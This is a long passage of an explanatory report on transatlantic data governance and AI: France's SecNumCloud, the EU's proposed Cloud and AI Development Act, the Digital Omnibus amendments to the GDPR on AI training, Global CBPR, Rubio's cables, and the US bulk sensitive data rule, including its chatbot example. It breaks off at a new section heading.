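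Secretary of State Marco Rubio has told American diplomats to defend the law abroad, according to International Business Times' *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback* (2026).

### What SecNumCloud demands

France has tried to deal with ownership and location together. Its national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards the SecNumCloud certificate to cloud services that pass an audit of their technical security and, since a 2022 revision, of their exposure to foreign law.

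A certified provider must have its registered office and main place of business in the EU, and store and process customers' data there. No single shareholder from outside the EU may hold more than 24% of its capital or voting rights, and together such shareholders may hold no more than 39%. The provider may buy technology from a foreign company, but that company must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data. The provider must also be able to keep the service running without outside help.

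A 2024 French law requires state bodies that use private clouds to protect especially sensitive data from access by non-EU governments, which in practice favours SecNumCloud services. SecNumCloud services can still use American technology. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, runs Google's cloud software in French data centres and obtained the SecNumCloud certificate in December 2025. Google doesn't control the data S3NS holds, so it can't simply hand it over in response to a CLOUD Act order. But if Washington stopped Google from supplying updates, S3NS could keep the existing software running only until it became outdated or insecure.

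### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. It would create four "assurance levels" for cloud services across the EU, and public bodies would have to buy services at the level that matches the sensitivity of their work. The Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria.

| Level | Who assesses the service | Can an American-controlled provider qualify? |
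|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider, then usually a national authority | Yes, with an EU company and EU data centres |
| 2 | An independent auditor, then a national authority | Yes, if it can prevent foreign access and disruption |
| 3 | As for level 2 | Only if the Commission has recognised the United States |
| 4 | As for level 2 | In practice, no |

At the first three levels, customers' data must stay in the EU unless the public body explicitly requires otherwise. Level 2 also requires staff to work in the EU, and level 3 requires them to be EU citizens as well.

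At levels 2 and 3, data generated by using the service also may not leave the EU or be used to train or fine-tune any AI system that a foreign company or government operates. If a Belgian ministry used an American company's cloud at level 2, the company could not use records of the ministry's activity to improve its models in California.

To recognise a country for level 3, the Commission would need to find that the country has a relevant adequacy decision, cannot force providers to disrupt service or enforce its sanctions in conflict with European law, and keeps its cloud market open to European companies. The Data Privacy Framework might satisfy the first condition. *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, by the law firm William Fry, nevertheless concludes that the CLOUD Act prevents an American company acting alone from qualifying for level 3.

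The same law makes level 2 difficult for American-controlled providers, which must show that they have prevented access by foreign governments. A European subsidiary can't do that with a promise if its parent in Seattle controls the data. It would need real operational separation, encryption keys that the parent can't reach, or both. William Fry expects about a fifth of public-sector work to fall into this level. Mondaq's republication of the firm's analysis, *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, gives a figure of around 1% for level 4.

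Governments would have a year after the law enters into force to assess which of their activities help to preserve public order, in areas such as defence, justice and policing, and which level each one needs. They would repeat the assessment every two years. If an assessment required a public body to change providers, the body would have at most 12 months to do so. The rest of the public sector would use at least level 1. A public body could depart from these rules in exceptional cases, including when no suitable certified service exists or the cost would be disproportionate.

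The proposal has critics on both sides. CCIA, a trade association whose members include large American technology companies, objects to it in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026). By contrast, Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion argue in Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help public buyers scale up open-source European alternatives. They object that it presents reliance on foreign providers as a question of sovereignty but regulates it as an information security risk. The criteria partly support them. A large American provider that already has European subsidiaries and data centres should reach level 1 fairly easily, and public bodies outside the sensitive areas could keep buying from it.

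The Act is not yet law because the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must first agree on a text. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November. Members of the Parliament had presented a draft report a week earlier, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). One dispute is over private companies that run critical services, such as energy networks. The Commission's version makes risk assessments voluntary for them at first, though it could later impose some obligations. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that the telecom companies like the draft overall but don't want mandatory requirements extended to private operators.

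### Cost, security and rented computing power

Data localisation can make a service more expensive because a provider must duplicate equipment and staff that it could otherwise share between continents. The proposal's exception for disproportionate cost implies as much. How much more European governments would pay depends on how many services reach the higher levels and compete for their business.

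Localisation can also weaken security. Ukraine used to require its government to keep important data inside the country. In February 2022, days before the Russian invasion, its parliament changed the law so that ministries could copy their data to clouds abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles. A rule covering the whole EU is less dangerous than a national one, because a provider can keep copies in countries as far apart as Finland and Portugal. But a smaller European company may have fewer security engineers than Amazon or Microsoft and see fewer attacks to learn from. Public bodies have to weigh a lower risk of American access against a possibly higher risk of criminal hacking, and a defence ministry may choose differently from a public body with less sensitive data.

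The immediate problem for AI developers is a lack of computing capacity in Europe. The Commission acknowledges that a shortage of data centres forces European companies to send critical work to large foreign providers. Mistral, the French company that European politicians often present as an alternative to OpenAI, agreed in 2024 to use Microsoft's cloud to train and run its models. It has since set out to build its own computing capacity near Paris, with chips from the American company Nvidia.

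The proposed Act's binding purchasing rules apply to public bodies, so a laboratory like Mistral could still rent American machines to train a model. But if the laboratory wanted to sell an AI service to a defence ministry, the ministry would probably have to check the cloud on which the model runs. To prevent shortages from getting worse, the Commission also wants to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity by 2030 and cut permit times to less than 18 months. Even then, Europe would depend on American suppliers for chips. The annexes leave hardware out of the assurance criteria, so a data centre full of Nvidia processors could still qualify for level 4.

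## The case for bringing European rules closer to American practice

The European Commission wants to keep sensitive government data out of American control, but it also wants to make it easier for developers, including American companies, to train AI on personal data. Its Digital Omnibus package would amend the GDPR. Most member states and the large technology trade associations support the package's main AI proposal, to expressly allow developers to rely on legitimate interest.

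Even then, Europe would remain stricter than the United States. A European developer would still need a legal ground to train on a public forum post, while an American developer usually doesn't need one for an American's post, because most American state privacy laws don't cover information that people have made public.

### Draghi's complaint about the GDPR

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the economic argument in a 2024 report for the Commission on European competitiveness. He argued that limits on storing and processing data create high compliance costs and make it harder to assemble large datasets for AI training. He also complained that member states apply the GDPR differently. American companies can build vast datasets privately, he wrote, and China can pool data through its central institutions. A year later, he called for a "radical simplification"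 of the GDPR and cited research that it had raised the cost of data by about 20% for European companies compared with American ones.

Industry groups have used Draghi's report ever since. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*, signed by associations of software, infrastructure and medical technology companies, cites Draghi in urging member states not to weaken the Omnibus. According to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission has promoted the package as saving €5 billion by 2029. That figure also covers changes to cookie rules and other digital laws, so it doesn't show how much the AI clause would save.

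The clause would address only part of Draghi's complaint. A single EU-wide rule could stop one national authority from rejecting a legal ground that another accepts. But each authority would still decide whether a particular developer had met the conditions, and developers would still have to do the paperwork.

### What the Commission proposed

A company that relies on legitimate interest to process personal data has to pass three tests. Its interest must be legitimate, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Under the Commission's proposed Article 88c, a company could rely on legitimate interest when it needs personal data to develop or operate an AI system or model. The three tests would still apply, with special weight for the interests of children, and the company would still need consent wherever another EU or national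 law explicitly requires it.

Article 88c also listed safeguards. A developer would have to limit the personal data it selects for training and testing, prevent the model from disclosing personal data it has retained, and tell people more about the processing. People would have an "unconditional right to object".

The word "operate" makes the clause much broader than a rule on training. An insurer that uses software to sort customers' complaints could cite Article 88c if the software is an AI system. If the software just follows a few fixed rules, the insurer would have to rely on the general provision alone, even though the customers' interests might be the same.

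Under the GDPR, legitimate interest alone doesn't justify using sensitive data, such as a gardening forum post that mentions a husband's Parkinson's diagnosis, and none of the existing exceptions fits web scraping well. The European Commission therefore proposed a new exception for developing and operating AI, on the condition that companies try to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any they find.

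### How the Council dropped the clause and then restored it

In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with the Commission's premise but thought Article 88c unnecessary, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. Member states initially turned against the article, and the Council explicitly opposed it in its draft of 15 April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

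Accounts of the next draft, dated 21 May, seem to conflict. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) lists the AI clause among the Commission reforms that the draft deleted. But Tar and Newman (2026), in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*, found new language suggesting that AI developers may rely on legitimate interest. Both accounts could be right if the Council put the language in a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation but creates no rule of its own.

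The governments that wanted more simplification were unhappy. Denmark wrote in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that it was difficult to see any real simplification for AI after Article 88c was removed. In late June, the Council postponed its agreement after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). AAVIT, a Czech industry association that had joined more than 30 others in an appeal over the negotiations, welcomed the delay.

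Ireland took over the Council's rotating presidency in July and revived the clause as Article 88bis. In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), ETUCE, Europe's federation of teachers' unions, objected that a leaked September draft had removed the Commission's safeguards on children, data minimisation, transparency and the right to object. According to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026), some governments pressed for a right to object, and the presidency added one.

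The member states agreed on their position on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Germany had asked in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) to exclude small and medium-sized companies and low-risk processing from the GDPR as far as EU law permits, so its vote was not a defence of strict privacy rules. Its objections in October included weak protection for trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment.

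Estonia, Bulgaria and Latvia raised a more basic objection to the AI clause, arguing that the GDPR should apply the same rules to every technology. Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify using real data, which they would then have to anonymise.

### What Article 88bis would permit

The Council's text, document ST 14756/26, keeps the Commission's main idea but changes the safeguards. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that companies could rely on legitimate interest, rather than consent, to process personal data when developing or operating AI. They would still have to weigh their interest against those of the people concerned, as the existing legal ground already requires.

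| | Commission's Article 88c | Council's Article 88bis |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Developing and operating AI | Developing and operating AI |
| Balancing test | Yes | Yes, through the existing Article 6 |
| Safeguards | Lists data minimisation, protection against disclosure and greater transparency | Refers to the general duty to take technical and organisational measures |
| Right to object | Unconditional | The existing right under Article 21 |

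The difference in the last row matters most to individuals. The Commission's version would let the woman on the gardening forum tell a developer to stop using her post without giving a reason. Under Article 21, she must object on grounds relating to her own situation, and the developer can refuse if it demonstrates compelling reasons that override her interests. Her husband's illness might well be a strong enough ground, but a dislike of AI companies would be a weaker one.

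Under either version, a person can't object if she doesn't know a developer has her data, and removing her post from a dataset doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it. The right is most useful when a company announces its plans before training and gives its users an easy way to refuse.

noyb says that the Council's references to safeguards and objection add nothing, because those rules would apply anyway. That is true for processing based on legitimate interest. But Cornelißen reads the text as extending the right to object to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground. Today the general right covers legitimate interest and public tasks, but not, for example, processing that a company needs to perform a contract. The extension would be a real gain for some users, though it wouldn't help people whose posts a developer has scraped, who have the right already.

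The Council's exception for sensitive data covers only information that ends up in training data incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, prevent it from appearing in the model's answers or reaching third parties. Developers that publish their model weights would find that last duty hard to meet.

### The definition of personal data

The Commission also wanted to change which information the GDPR covers. It based the proposal partly on *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS)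 that the agency hadn't told them Deloitte would receive their data.

The Court held that the comments were personal data because they expressed the opinions of the people who wrote them. It also held that coded data isn't necessarily personal for everyone who receives it, so the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no reasonable means of identifying those people. But the agency had the key to the codes, and its duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments. It therefore had to tell them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

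Suppose a hospital in Lyon replaces patients' names with codes and sends their records to a small AI company in Tallinn. If the company can't identify the patients, the GDPR may not apply to its training on the records, even though it still applies to the hospital. The Commission's definition would have written this relative approach into law and specified that data would not become personal for the company merely because a later recipient might be able to identify the patients.

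That addition would have gone further than the Court did. Under earlier case law, which the Court repeated in *Banco Popular*, data is personal when a company makes it available to someone who can identify the people concerned. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that European Data Protection Supervisor Wojciech Wiewiórowski warned the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". A narrower definition would also limit the transfer rules, which apply only to personal data.

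The Council kept the existing definition, a choice France and Poland had welcomed in the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), with France citing the Court's latest case law. But the Council put much of the relative approach into a new Article 25a. Under Cornelißen's reading, the company in Tallinn could treat the coded records as non-personal while it can't identify the patients. If it passed them to an insurer that could identify the patients, the GDPR would apply again. A contractor working on the hospital's behalf would always be subject to the GDPR.

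This is closer to the judgment than the Commission's proposal, but it still gives AI developers a useful exemption. Much depends on how carefully companies judge whether they can identify someone. A medical record without a name may still contain a rare disease, a small town and a date of surgery, and AI models are good at connecting such details.

### Digital expropriation or existing practice?

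In noyb's *AI* (2026), published two days after the Council's agreement, Max Schrems called the text "a digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb argues that AI processing would automatically become lawful, even for decades-old chats and for people who have never used an AI company's products. It expects American companies to benefit most, because few European ones have comparable amounts of data or money.

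Supporters reply that the clause mainly confirms what companies already do. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) acknowledge that private companies often rely on legitimate interest to scrape training data. In 2025, a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from relying on the same legal basis to use adults' public posts. *Digital Regulation*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, finds that the Commission's proposals add legal certainty without a "fundamental policy reversal". *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, considers the clause one of three genuine gains in the Omnibus.

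The supporters are right about the legal ground, and noyb exaggerates when it describes the processing as automatically lawful, because a developer could still lose the balancing test. But the supporters' reply is less convincing for sensitive data, where companies would gain a new exception.

Critics also have a better argument than the charge of expropriation. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, from a network of digital rights groups, warns that the clause could create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. ETUCE makes a similar point about students and teachers. If Parliament and the Council write AI development into the GDPR as a legitimate interest, a judge may give that interest more weight than one the law doesn't mention. The risk depends on the final wording. A sentence stating that the clause creates no presumption in the company's favour would remove much of it,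 and supporters who say they only want clarity would give up little.

Legal certainty may also be worth less than its supporters hope. CIPL, a policy group that consulted data protection officers at leading companies, found that the use of legitimate interest varies widely with the technology and the stage of development (CIPL 2025), so a company would still need to analyse each project. White cites the lawyer Lokke Moerel, who believes the Commission's original AI amendments would create more problems than they solve.

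Some of the professionals who would apply the clause dislike it too. In a survey of 114 senior compliance staff in financial services by the Compliance Institute, an Irish professional body, 64% opposed the proposal (Kitson, 2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*). The result shows unease in an industry that should welcome less paperwork. But Kitson describes the proposal as letting organisations use data without first obtaining consent, which many already do. Respondents may therefore have rejected something broader than the actual change.

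### A divided Parliament

The European Parliament doesn't expect to agree on its position until February 2027. It can begin negotiating a final law with the Council and the Commission only after that, so developers can't yet rely on Article 88bis.

Two members lead the work. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian Social Democrat, rejects compromises on data protection and doubts that weakening fundamental rights will make Europe more competitive. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative who used to run Meta's EU affairs office, wants "a real deregulation agenda" and believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. Ströbele Romero reported in October that the two were working through more than 1,500 amendments.

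The Greens, the Social Democrats and the Left proposed the most protective amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, an online analysis with its own scoring system. Those groups don't have a majority, so they would need support from the centre or individual conservatives to remove Article 88bis. An agreement that keeps the article but restores the unconditional right to object proposed by the Commission seems at least as likely, because both versions already accept legitimate interest.

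### Has American law moved towards Europe?

Congress came closest to adopting a European-style law in 2022. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have allowed companies to collect only the personal data they needed for a product someone had requested or for another listed purpose. This resembled the GDPR's requirement that companies have a legal ground for processing personal data. A House committee approved the bill 53 to 2, but the full House never voted on it. California's leaders feared it would replace their state's law with weaker protection, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the relevant Senate committee, objected to its enforcement provisions.

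Cantwell then helped write the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, which also would have limited data collection and let individuals sue. House Republican leaders opposed it, and the committee cancelled a planned vote that June. The SECURE Data Act of 2026 instead follows the opt-out model of most state laws, so it is further from the GDPR than either failed bill.

States have borrowed more from Europe. Virginia's 2021 law, a model for many others, uses the GDPR's terms "controller" and "processor", requires consent for sensitive data and makes companies assess risky processing. California created a specialised privacy agency. Maryland went further in 2024, limiting collection to what a company reasonably needs to provide the product a consumer requested and banning the sale of sensitive data.

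California also requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. This provides some of the transparency that European law demands, but developers don't have to justify using the data. The states have adopted many of the GDPR's rights and much of its vocabulary while leaving most public web pages available for training.

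### Was the Omnibus a response to American pressure?

The US government wanted looser European technology rules. In a joint trade statement in August 2025, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". In November, days after the Commission presented the Omnibus, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in Europe's digital rules. The timing makes it reasonable to suspect that the Omnibus was a concession to the United States.

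The European campaign for simplification began before Donald Trump returned to office. Draghi published his report in September 2024, and EU leaders called for a sharp reduction in regulatory burdens in their Budapest Declaration that November. FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), an industry statement, cites that declaration and the leaders' conclusions of March 2025 as the basis for reform. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Berjon criticises many of the Commission's proposals but also traces the impulse behind them to Draghi's report and two other European reports.

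The negotiations in the Council also point to domestic motives. Denmark complained that the drafts no longer met the political mandate for simplification, and Germany wanted relief for small companies. If American pressure had been decisive, it would be hard to explain why member states rejected the AI clause in April 2026, or why it returned after a group of European governments demanded a more ambitious text.

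American companies had other ways to influence the law. They belong to European trade associations that lobbied for the Omnibus. noyb also notes that most American AI companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, which held the Council presidency when the clause returned. Ireland has its own economic reasons to keep those companies satisfied, so its domestic motives can also serve American interests. The documents indicate that the Omnibus originated mainly in Europe, but they don't rule out that trade tensions made some governments more willing to accept it.

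Salla wants to link the two issues openly by including European data in trade talks with Washington, so that American companies at least have to pay for it. She would prefer the data to stay in Europe for European companies to use. Under Article 88bis, however, a developer that met the conditions could train on Europeans' data without giving Europe anything in return.

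## The American case for open flows among partners and limits on adversaries

The US government wants personal data to move freely between the United States and the countries it trusts. It treats foreign rules that keep data within a country's borders as trade barriers and argues that they also hold back AI. Its own restrictions target adversaries. Since April 2025, it has barred American companies from selling large sets of sensitive data about Americans to buyers linked to China, Russia and four other countries.

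American law generally lets a company send personal data anywhere unless the government has singled out the recipient, whereas the GDPR requires a legal mechanism before any transfer to a third country.

### What Rubio told American diplomats

In a cable dated 18 February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio ordered diplomats to lobby against foreign laws on how American technology companies handle people's data. Reuters saw the cable, and CP24 published its report as *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026). Rubio wrote that such laws disrupt data flows, raise costs and "limit Artificial Intelligence (AI) and cloud services", and that they expand government control in ways that can enable censorship. He told diplomats to track new proposals and gave them talking points for the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (Global CBPR), a certification scheme.

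Data localisation can directly hold back AI. Suppose a bank wants to train a fraud detector on payments from three countries because criminals use the same tricks in all of them. If each country requires payment records to stay within its borders, the bank must train three weaker models or use more complicated methods that don't combine the records.

But Rubio also called the GDPR "unnecessarily burdensome". The GDPR doesn't require anyone to store data in Europe, and an American company can keep European data in Virginia if it meets the conditions for a transfer. His argument about AI is therefore stronger against strict localisation than against the GDPR.

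American trade officials largely disregard such differences. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, examined a US government report that lists more than 30 countries with restrictions on cross-border data. The report groups Canada's plan for a sovereign cloud with China's ban on foreign cloud providers. Geist objects that it never mentions the CLOUD Act, the American law that prompted the Canadian plan.

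Rubio's cable of 16 July responded to a problem the US government had caused. On 12 June, the Trump administration had barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, on national security grounds, and the company abruptly suspended access worldwide. The government lifted the ban later that month, but European politicians had already begun to talk about an American "kill switch". Rubio told diplomats to answer that there was no "magic button", according to *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of US tech* (2026), a Reuters report published by ARY News.

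The July cable also told diplomats to fight "digital sovereignty", which it defined very broadly to cover limits on American companies' access to foreign markets, localisation requirements, network fees and local rules on content moderation. Diplomats were to promote American AI as the best available and describe building a rival from scratch as a waste of time and resources. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back on American tech*, when Reuters asked for comment, the State Department pointed to an editorial by Jacob Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs. Helberg had called efforts to replace American technology with native AI "backward and counterproductive".

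On 23 November, Rubio gave diplomats until 19 December to raise the CLOUD Act with foreign governments. The act lets American prosecutors demand data that a provider controls, wherever it is stored. The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns as Rubio directs diplomats to defend* (2026), which draws on Reuters, lists his main points: American law has safeguards, including Justice Department oversight and a right to judicial review; many other countries have similar powers; and the CLOUD Act differs from Chinese laws that compel companies to hand over data without due process or appeal.

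Rubio named France's SecNumCloud certificate and the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act as measures that shut out American providers, and warned that the idea had spread to Malaysia. He feared governments would write it into binding rules and public tenders. The cable was at least his fourth in about a year defending American technology companies. It followed the two earlier ones in 2026 and a campaign against the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content.

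### What a Global CBPR certificate proves

Global CBPR grew out of a scheme that the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum created in 2011. The United States and six partners set up a separate forum in 2022 so that countries outside the region could join. By mid-2025 the new forum had nine members: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Australia, Japan, South Korea, the Philippines, Singapore and Taiwan. The United Kingdom was an associate, a status that lets a government take part in the forum's work before its companies can be certified at home.

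Suppose a cloud company in California wants a certificate. It fills in a questionnaire about how it informs people, limits data collection, secures data and corrects mistakes. An approved certifier, called an accountability agent, checks the answers against about 50 requirements and asks for changes where the company does not meet them. The certifier also handles complaints and reviews the company every year. If the company breaks its promises, a national regulator (the FTC in the United States) can take action.

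A Japanese retailer can then send customer data to the California company without asking each customer for consent, because Japan accepts the certificate as evidence of adequate safeguards. Singapore also recognises certified recipients. The retailer must still obey Japan's other privacy rules.

An outside check is an advantage over the Data Privacy Framework, which lets companies verify their own compliance. But American companies choose and pay their certifiers, which gives certifiers a reason to be lenient. In 2014, the FTC accused TRUSTe, now one of the American certifiers, of skipping more than 1,000 annual reviews for its own privacy seals, and TRUSTe settled the case.

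The larger difference from European adequacy is that a CBPR certifier examines a company's practices, not the surveillance laws of the country where it operates. A company could meet every requirement and still have to give customers' data to its government, so certification alone can't show essential equivalence.

In its 2019 adequacy decision for Japan, the Commission said that Japanese companies could not rely on the older Asia-Pacific certificate to pass European data to another country. It considered the certificate's protection clearly lower, and noted that the scheme creates no binding commitment between the sender and the recipient.

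Supporters of Global CBPR prefer it partly because countries with different laws can join. Essential equivalence requires far more of a government, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes the American-backed scheme as a more flexible alternative. Cory (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission on China, recommended promoting the scheme and putting into practice the principles on government access to data that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in 2022. Those principles cover government access, which the certificate does not, but they create no court where a foreigner could complain.

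### The bulk data rule

The Justice Department issued its own transfer restrictions in December 2024, under an executive order that President Biden had signed that February. The department's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) explained that no federal law categorically stopped Americans from giving hostile states access to such data through ordinary business deals, so a foreign intelligence service might be able to buy the data instead of hacking a company to get it.

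The department cited a *WIRED* investigation that used location data from an American broker to track phones at military sites in Germany. The magazine found signals from up to 189 devices inside Büchel Air Base, where the United States reportedly stores nuclear weapons. Officials worried that AI would make such data more dangerous, because software can search millions of records for people to blackmail or target with propaganda.

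The rule names six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also applies to "covered persons", such as foreign companies based in those countries or at least 50% owned by them, and people who mainly live there. The Department of Justice can add others to a public list. The department set a different threshold for each kind of data, according to its fact sheet, *Justice Department Issues Final Rule to Address Urgent National Security Risks*.

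| Data about Americans | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as proteins and gene activity | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face images and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | 10,000 people |
| Certain identifiers, such as names linked to social security numbers | 100,000 people |

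A company must add up the data involved over the previous 12 months, so it can't avoid the rule by selling records in small batches. If a dataset mixes several kinds of data, the lowest threshold applies. The rule applies even if the company encrypts the records or removes names. In that respect it is broader than the GDPR, which doesn't cover truly anonymous data. The rule also covers any amount of location data from listed government sites, and any amount of sensitive data that a seller markets as belonging to current or recent government staff.

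The rule bans data brokerage with covered persons, which includes selling them data or licensing access to it. It also bans any deal that gives them bulk genetic or similar molecular data, or the human samples from which they could extract it. Companies that follow federal security requirements may still sign supplier contracts with covered persons, employ them and accept their investment. For example, an American hospital chain can't sell 20,000 patient records to a laboratory in Beijing, but it may employ a programmer in Shanghai if it protects the records with measures such as encryption and access controls.

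The rule exempts much ordinary business, so banks can process payments, multinationals can run their payrolls and drug companies can submit trial data to regulators. It also excludes data that anyone can lawfully find in government records or widely distributed media.

Under the rule, Americans can still sell bulk data to buyers in friendly countries. The buyer must promise by contract not to pass it to a country of concern or a covered person. This requirement resembles the Data Privacy Framework's condition on onward transfers, though its purpose is narrower. A German advertising company that buys Americans' location data must keep it from China, but the rule gives those Americans no say in how the company uses it.

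The rule took effect in April 2025, and full enforcement began on 9 July, according to *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for “bulk data”*, an analysis by the law firm Constangy. Companies that break the rule risk civil and criminal penalties. It was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026, under the title *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*.

### When a chatbot counts as a data broker

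The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* (2025), the legal text on banned sales, contains a single example, which concerns AI. The American subsidiary of a company based in a country of concern develops a chatbot in the United States and trains it on bulk sensitive data about Americans. The chatbot can reveal people's health data in its answers, although this isn't its main purpose. The subsidiary sells subscriptions around the world, including to its parent.

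The subsidiary breaks the law by selling its parent a subscription to the chatbot. Training the chatbot isn't a violation, because an American company is using the data in the United States. A chatbot licence doesn't necessarily give customers access to the training data, but this subsidiary knows, or should know, that a subscriber could extract the data with the right prompts. The subscription counts as data brokerage because the parent didn't collect the data from the patients itself. The parent is also a covered person, so the deal is illegal even though the contract never mentions training data.

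The sale would probably be lawful if the chatbot couldn't reveal the data. If the chatbot held health data on only 5,000 people, the deal would fall below the threshold. The subsidiary could also refuse to sell subscriptions to covered persons, though it would still need other foreign subscribers to promise not to pass the data on.

Under this approach, American officials need to know only what a customer could get out of the model. They don't have to decide whether its weights contain personal data, a question that divides European lawyers. A developer that never tests for leaks can't safely claim it didn't know about them, because the standard includes what it should have known. But the example involves paid subscriptions, so it doesn't settle what happens when a developer publishes its weights for free.

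The exception for public data also limits the rule's effect on AI. The rule could cover a model trained on hospital records or insurance claims. If the woman on the gardening forum were American, it probably wouldn't cover her public post about her husband's illness, even if a chatbot repeated the post word for word to a user in Beijing. Most text that developers collect from open websites is therefore outside the American rule but still subject to the GDPR.

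### Is the American position consistent?

The United States objects to other countries' controls on data transfers but has adopted its own. American officials can argue that the US controls serve a different purpose. The bulk data rule protects national security by keeping specific kinds of data from six hostile states, and it doesn't require companies to store data in the United States. The GDPR's transfer rules cover every kind of personal data and every third country, including close allies. On this view, Europe is restricting data flows between allies over a dispute about commercial privacy.

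American and European restrictions differ in scope, but the contrast between American security concerns and European privacy concerns is weaker. Both Schrems cases concerned a foreign government's access to data held by companies, which is also the Justice Department's worry about China. The two sides also use similar ownership tests. A foreign company that is half Chinese-owned is a covered person under the American rule, and a provider with too much non-EU ownership can't get a SecNumCloud certificate.

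Rubio replies that American courts make the comparison with China unfair. That is a good answer for the CLOUD Act, because a provider can go before a judge. He is also right that other governments claim similar powers. Under the EU's e-evidence regulation, which began to apply in August 2026, authorities in one member state can order a provider serving the EU to produce data wherever it is stored. But these arguments don't cover Section 702, the surveillance power at the centre of Schrems II.

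Americans also object when an ally's law might reach their data. In July 2026, Senator Ron Wyden's office published a letter in which he asked the administration whether a Canadian bill would let Canada demand that companies such as Apple and Google help it spy on Americans (Office of Senator Wyden, 2026). Wyden wanted explicit protections in the data-access agreement that the two countries were negotiating. Europeans make a similar complaint about American law, and Wyden's letter suggests that a country's status as a trusted partner isn't enough to reassure Americans either.

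The government's requests for other countries' data have also drawn criticism at home. Some of its health data agreements with African countries required direct log-ins to national systems. In August 2026, senators wrote to Rubio that these terms were at odds with how the United States protects Americans' data (Office of Senator Warnock, *Letter to Secretary Rubio on Health Data Sharing Agreements with African Countries*, 2026).

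Bert Hubert, a Dutch cloud expert who used to help oversee his country's intelligence services, told Reuters that the previous administration tried to woo European customers, while the current one demands that Europeans disregard privacy rules that could hinder American business. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had some sympathy for the safety concerns behind the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, but he thought the administration's use of tariffs and sanctions against allies made its sales pitch hard to believe. He said European companies that depend on American AI fear that Washington could later use it as an economic weapon.

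European governments don't reject the idea of a trusted circle. According to a Council progress report cited in EconoTimes' *Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026), the Cloud and AI Development Act should keep most of the market open to "like-minded partners". The Council aims to adopt the law in the last quarter of 2027. But American-controlled companies can reach level 3 only if the Commission finds that Washington can't force providers to disrupt their services. The June ban made that finding harder to reach, even though it lasted less than a month.

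## Countries that seek recognition from Brussels and Washington

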